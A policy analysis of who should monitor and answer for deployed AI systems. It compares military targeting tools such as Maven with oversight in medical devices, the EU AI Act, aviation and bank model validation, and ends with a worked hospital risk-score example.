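One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means establishing that a system is reliable, robust and under control. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not name an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. The memorandum partly addresses this objection by ordering the director of national intelligence, the secretary of war and the director of the National Security Agency to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance. They must also submit standard testing methods, including methods for the "sustainment" of high-security systems.

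These are orders to write documents, however, and the memorandum does not assign anyone to monitor systems in the field. Monitoring is formally part of the policy, because the memorandum defines a controllable system as one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor and correct. It also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and repairing failures, including gradual loss of performance and attacks by adversaries, but none of its orders uses that term or gives the job to anyone.

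It does hold commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't mention whether a system's recommendations are correct.

Some of the missing detail may be in a classified annex or a separate policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, both of which the memorandum called for within 90 days. The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had required agencies to keep monitoring high-impact AI after deployment, so it matters whether the new policy restores the requirement.

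### What Congress has required and proposed

The defence act for 2026 gives the AI office the clearest legal duty so far. Basumallik and colleagues explain that, under section 1533, the office leads a team that must write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethics, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive this requirement because it is set by statute.

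The schedule is slow. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, which is 22 months after the Minab strike. A vendor that replaced its model every four months could retire five versions in those 22 months. The law also lets the department decide what level of performance is good enough.

The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Maven is far above that threshold. A tool that 40 specialists use to choose the most sensitive targets would fall below it, even though each of its errors could do more harm than thousands of errors in an office assistant. Basumallik and colleagues also object that only a few people may have access to the most powerful systems. A threshold based on the output's purpose would fit the law's idea of risk better than a count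 of users.

Section 1513 also requires a security framework that addresses data poisoning and adversarial tampering, and the department must extend it to contractors. The department has to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI down. Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. If the directive doesn't cover a targeting tool, waiving that tool's tests would not trigger this notice.

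The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, which it finished in June 2026, goes considerably further. The Arms Control Association reports that it would require systems to:

- give their human controllers adequate monitoring data
- let people intervene, shut the system down or take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection

It would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The toolkit already asks teams to report near misses, but a law would make such a repository harder to abandon.

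The records could matter most. After a strike like the one at Minab, a saved copy of what the system displayed, with the age of each source, could show within hours whether planners had seen the database warnings. It would also let auditors compare rejected and accepted targets.

The committee's draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is the right test of how systems handle deception, but it is expensive because testers have to keep inventing new attacks. The office has half its former staff and, if the budget request passes, will have a third of its former funding.

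*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. The House released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, regional test hubs and a shared repository for test and evaluation. The summer's proposals on target records and decision support are not law, and negotiators may change or drop them until both chambers pass the same bill.

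### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has one policy for all its AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which took effect in November 2024. It covers decision support as well as weapons, so it applies to a planning tool whether or not the tool counts as part of a missile system. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow throughout a system's life.

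The policy also requires major organisations within the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the rules. A British programme manager who notices drift therefore has a designated person to tell, in addition to a checklist like the one an American counterpart has. However, the officer works for the organisation that wants to use the system, and the ministry can change the policy without a vote in Parliament. Public evidence of how often these officers have stopped or restricted a system is hard to find.

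NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life cycle, within clearly defined uses. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, formed in 2022, helps members apply the principles and has worked on a certification standard. The board is a forum for advice and common standards and has no power to inspect national forces.

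In 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's missions. Much of the intelligence in such a system comes from member states, which may not reveal how they collected it. If one country's entry for a target is out of date, staff from another country may be unable to check the original source. NATO can test the shared software, but it depends on its members to keep their data current.

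### The duty to verify a target

International law places the duty to check a target on the people who attack it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States isn't, but its military manual accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

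When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The law can therefore reasonably require more of a planner who puts a fixed building on a target list months before a war than of a commander under fire, who may have seconds to decide.

Decision-support software affects this standard in two opposite ways. It can shorten the time people spend on each target, but it can also make checks feasible that used to take too long. Suppose a program needs ten seconds to compare an old image of a building with a new one. Checking 13,000 targets would take about 36 hours on one computer, or under four hours on ten. If the program flagged 5% of them and each flag took an analyst half an hour to examine, 50 analysts could get through all 650 in less than a day. A force able to generate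 that many targets would find it difficult to argue that it couldn't check them.

Verifying a label in Maven's output requires evidence that could contradict it, such as a recent image or a report from someone who has seen the site. Checking the output against the DIA database it came from does not verify the label.

Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard is hard to apply to Minab, where evidence of the school existed but had not reached the target database. The warnings that commanders bypassed also matter, because someone who knows data is old has less excuse for relying on it than someone misled by the system. A state may breach its duty to take precautions even if no individual committed a war crime, so the question of war crimes, on which the UN mission made a finding, is not the only legal one.

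Article 36 of the same treaty also requires states, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Whether decision support counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare is disputed, since the software doesn't injure anyone by itself. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that reviews should include AI decision-support systems because these systems shape how forces conduct attacks.

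The requirement for legal review needs a limit, because even maps and radios shape attacks. A workable rule would be to review only software that supplies a judgment planners are legally expected to make, such as whether a building is military. Under that rule, a target-ranking system would need a review but a mapping program wouldn't. The review would also have to specify which changes require a new one, much as Directive 3000.09 does for weapons, or it would soon describe a version no longer in use.

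Even then, the two duties apply mainly when a state adopts a system and when its forces attack. A model can gradually lose accuracy between those two points. Commanders may be unable to detect the decline from a single target, and the treaty doesn't specify who should track the error rate across thousands of targets.

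## Which institutions should be accountable for deployed systems?

Civilian sectors haven't settled who should track a deployed system's errors either. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues reported on, participants asked "Who should do monitoring?" and also "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These need separate answers, because the organisation that notices a failure may have no power to stop the system. Accountability involves five tasks:

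- **Setting the threshold:** deciding in advance how much error is too much
- **Collecting evidence:** measuring whether the system still meets the threshold
- **Ordering a halt:** restricting the system or switching it off
- **Investigating failures:** finding out why the system failed and how to prevent a repeat
- **Compensating harm:** paying the people whom the failure hurt

The table shows who mainly does each task in four civilian settings.

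| Task | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | US airlines | Large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Maker proposes, FDA reviews | Developer, within legal requirements | Aviation regulator | The bank |
| Evidence | Maker and hospitals | Developer and deployer | Airlines, crews and the regulator | The bank's own validators |
| Halt | Maker, hospital or FDA | Deployer, developer or national authority | Airline or regulator | The bank |
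| Investigation | Maker | Developer, with the authorities | Independent board | The bank's validators and auditors |
| Compensation | Courts | Courts | Airline, then courts | Courts and regulators |

### Medical devices

US makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 in a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but its breakdown by product type implies a share of at most 82%. Under either figure, most of the devices had few reports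 or none.

That doesn't show that the two products are worse than the rest, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and some makers may report more diligently. The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but the text of both indicated that the device wasn't responsible.

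Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that a gradual loss of accuracy produces no single event to report. Suppose 50 hospitals use a risk score, and each has 200 patients a year whose condition deteriorates. If the share that the score catches falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 3,000 patients a year instead of 2,000. Each of the extra 1,000 looks just like the expected misses, so none seems worth reporting. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* points to an additional safeguard for drugs, the FDA's Sentinel system, which searches health data for signs of harm. Radiology AI has had no comparable ongoing assessment.

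The 9% figure for surveillance plans, cited earlier from Dolin and colleagues, comes from a 2024 review of the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of those documents, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. The true share with plans could be higher, because a plan may not include such a study or appear in the public documents, but a study described in a document may never have taken place. The figure is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell how a maker monitors its device, but weak evidence about how many makers do so. It also leaves out decision support exempt from FDA regulation.

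The FDA has since gone further in its 2025 draft guidance, which isn't binding but recommends that manufacturers have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*).

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. About half the recalls apparently came without warning in public reports, although the search relied on matching names and may have missed some reports.

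Makers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. They recalled 2.1% of standalone software, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware. Software may fail less often, or its failures may be harder to notice than a broken part. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found lower rates of recalls and adverse events for AI devices than for others on the same route to market. These low rates are less reassuring because the reporting system cannot detect a gradual decline in performance.

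### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale according to a written plan. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also monitor the system and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. The deployer is the organisation most likely to see bad inputs, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

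Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system, but must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could hide the cause. Once notified of an incident, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, these reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because older device rules already cover injuries.

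Hardly any of this has been put into practice. The European Union postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because, according to the amending regulation, technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet.

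Older systems get a longer exemption. If a design is lawfully on the market before the start date, its maker can keep selling new copies without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy an exempt risk score in 2029. The exemption also gives makers a reason to delay major changes, including ones that would make a system more reliable.

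The amending regulation gives the Commission's AI Office powers to enter premises, demand access to systems, order companies to keep data and impose fines. But these powers apply mainly to systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities remain responsible for medical devices.

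The Act's military exemption applies regardless of who supplies the system, so a targeting tool could contribute to civilian deaths without anyone having to file an incident report. The Act would cover the same image-analysis software if a civilian agency used it for a listed purpose, such as border control.

### Aviation

Aviation separates learning from punishment more thoroughly than the other sectors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US civil air accidents and is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, but the board reaches its own conclusions. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board can only recommend changes, which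 the FAA can reject.

Crews can also report mistakes that didn't cause an accident. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same terrain weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The warning stayed inside one organisation, much like the American analyst's note about the school in Minab.

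The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to this problem. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA has no power over anyone's licence, so people have less to fear from telling it the truth.

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control all contributed, so nobody can say how much of this record is due to investigation and protected reporting. Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because the number filed depends on how willing people are to report.

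The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what happens when evidence of a fault doesn't lead to action. In October 2018, a plane crashed off Indonesia after its software acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Within weeks, investigators had drawn attention to the sensor. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. Investigators had no power to ground the fleet. The FAA did, but it let the planes keep flying. In March 2019, a second plane crashed in Ethiopia after a similar fault, bringing the total to 346 deaths.

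In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched just over three years of earlier FAA data and found more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the same airport. The FAA had this data before the collision, but nobody had set a threshold that would have forced a decision.

On international flights, an airline must also generally pay up to roughly $200,000 in proven damages for a passenger's death or injury, whether or not it was at fault. It can avoid paying damages above that limit by showing that it wasn't negligent.

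### Bank models

Banks rely on employees who didn't build a model to check it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, calls this "effective challenge". These employees need expertise, independence, and enough standing to get a model changed. Validators normally examine a model before its first use, and the bank then compares the model's outputs with real outcomes. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds its code and data.

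The guidance is voluntary, so regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

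Validation can fail when validators lack the standing to resist pressure. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model for one of its trading units, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. Part of the model ran on spreadsheets, one of which divided by a sum instead of an average. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's own inquiry found that the unit had pressed for quick approval and that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result. Regulators had published the original model risk guidance only nine months before the approval. This one failure doesn't show how often validation works, and good evidence is scarce because the errors that validators catch rarely become public.

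### Five candidates

The sectors differ partly because no candidate is strong on everything that monitoring requires.

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, but often not local inputs or outcomes | High on the model | Low | Sometimes, by withdrawing the product |
| Deployer | Inputs, outcomes and users, but often not the model | Varies widely | Partial, since it chose the system | Yes, for its own use |
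| Clinician or commander | The case in front of them | High on the case, usually low on the model | Partial | Yes, for their own decisions |
| Independent tester or investigator | Whatever law or contract provides | High if well funded | High, unless the developer pays | Usually none |
| Courts | What the parties disclose after harm | Borrowed from expert witnesses | High | Rarely, and slowly |

**The developer** can compare results from all its customers, which makes a shared fault easier to find. In the 50-hospital example, detecting the fall from 80% to 70% takes about 110 deteriorating patients, using the earlier formula for audits. One hospital would need nearly seven months to see that many, while all 50 together would need about four days. But if the fault affected only one hospital, the combined rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, and the developer would probably miss it. The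 developer also has a financial reason to treat bad results as a customer's problem.

**The deployer** is better placed to find local faults, and it can stop using the system without anyone's permission. In 2023 Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should validate models repeatedly on their own patients instead of relying on outside studies. This argument is strong for large hospitals, but a small hospital may not have enough cases or staff to do the validation.

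Clinicians and commanders decide what to do with each output, so they can reasonably answer for ignoring a warning or skipping a check they had time to make, but not for an error rate that becomes visible only across thousands of cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Always holding the clinician responsible would also give developers and hospitals less reason to fix the system.

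Proposals for independent bodies differ in whether they would act before or after a failure. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. In 2024 Shah and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Laboratories can compare products under the same conditions, but they can't reproduce a hospital's missing blood tests or a target database's old labels. An investigator who arrives after a failure can examine the real inputs if someone has kept them. Participants in the workshops also complained that third-party evaluations are often "one-off events", so they detect drift poorly.

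Courts can force companies to disclose documents and pay damages. That gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason not to collect evidence that a claimant could use against them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes claims easier by treating software as a product. It also lets a court presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

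Courts are much less useful to victims of military errors. US law bars damages claims that arise from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. Congress has authorised voluntary payments to civilians harmed by US forces, but victims have no right to them.

The comparison favours dividing the tasks. The deployer should have the power to halt the system, because it can act fastest, and should share the work of collecting evidence with the developer. Someone who gains nothing from the system's use should approve the threshold. An outside body should investigate, and a regulator should be required to respond publicly to its findings by a deadline. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for stopping a system while the investigation continues.

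### Secrecy, cost, delay and diffused blame

Developers want to protect their code, as armed forces do their intelligence sources. Bank regulators say validators can learn a lot about a vendor's model without seeing the code, by comparing its outputs with outcomes. Military aviation offers a precedent for investigating secret systems. After a serious crash, the US Air Force typically runs a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate one whose report it can publish. A command could treat a mistaken strike the same way, publishing the cause and the remedy while withholding the source of the intelligence. Investigators may therefore need security clearances, but secrecy is a poor reason not to investigate.

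Cost is a more serious obstacle for small deployers. At 15 minutes a case, the 250-case audit described earlier takes an expert about 63 hours. The bank guidance recommends matching the effort to the model's importance, so a minor scheduling tool would get less scrutiny than a sepsis score. Small hospitals could also pool their results. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. For some tests before release, however, the developer would pay the testing body directly, which could make that body reluctant to fail a customer.

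Critics also worry that oversight will keep useful systems from people who need them. Advocates of monitoring reply that most of it happens after release and so needn't delay access. Under the bank guidance, an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Full investigations are slow, and the NTSB's often take a year or more, which is another reason to let deployers halt a system on suspicion and restart it later. But halting can also do harm if the fallback is worse than the faulty system.

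Dividing the tasks among several organisations makes it easier for each to blame another. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes deployers who regard their duties under the AI Act as "the vendor's job". Palantir and some Pentagon officials similarly disagreed after Minab about who should have caught the old data. The bank guidance's remedy is to name the people responsible for each activity. This works only if those people also have the access and authority they need, since otherwise they may be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

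Monitoring should also cover how staff use a system, because they may misuse one that works as designed. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that monitoring only the algorithm's performance risks downplaying the role of the people around it. In Ren and colleagues' study, problems with how people used a device were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled products.

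### A hospital risk score

Suppose one of the 50 hospitals updates its records software, and the new version stops sending oxygen readings for a quarter of patients. The risk score treats each missing reading as normal, so it now catches only 40% of deteriorating patients in that group, while still catching 80% of the others. Overall, the share it catches falls from 80% to 70%. If the hospital has 200 deteriorating patients a year, it can expect the score to miss 60 of them instead of 40.

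The developer's brochure gives a sensitivity of 80%, but the contract doesn't set a minimum for this hospital, so nobody has clearly broken a promise if sensitivity there is 70%. The hospital could have avoided this by agreeing on a minimum of, say, 75% before it switched the score on. A clinical safety committee that hadn't chosen the product would be suitable to approve that figure.

A count of missing readings would reveal the fault within days. But nobody makes that count if the hospital assumes the developer is watching the inputs and the developer never receives them. An audit of outcomes would take more than six months to find the same problem, and the developer's combined figures would barely change.

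A nurse may be the first to notice that the score looks too low for a patient who is struggling to breathe. She can ignore it for that patient but probably can't switch it off for the whole hospital. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause the sepsis alerts. A hospital should name someone on every shift who can switch the score off, and tell staff how to monitor patients without it.

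The developer and the records company can each blame the other with some justification, because the records company sent blanks and the score treated them as normal. If the score is exempt from regulation as a medical device, the duty to report device failures to the FDA may not apply, and the other 49 hospitals may never learn of the fault. An outside investigator could warn them, but only if the hospital has kept a record of what the score received and displayed.

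**Compensation.** Courts commonly require a claimant to show that a fault more likely than not caused the harm. Of the 60 patients whom the score missed, it would have missed 40 even without the fault, so each patient has only a one-in-three chance of having been missed because of it. All 60 could therefore lose their claims, although the fault caused 20 of the misses. Records of the inputs would show that 30 of the missed patients had no oxygen reading, and that the score would have caught 20 of those 30 if the readings had arrived. Each of the 30 could then show a two-in-three chance that the fault caused the miss, but they would still have to prove that an alert would have led to better treatment.
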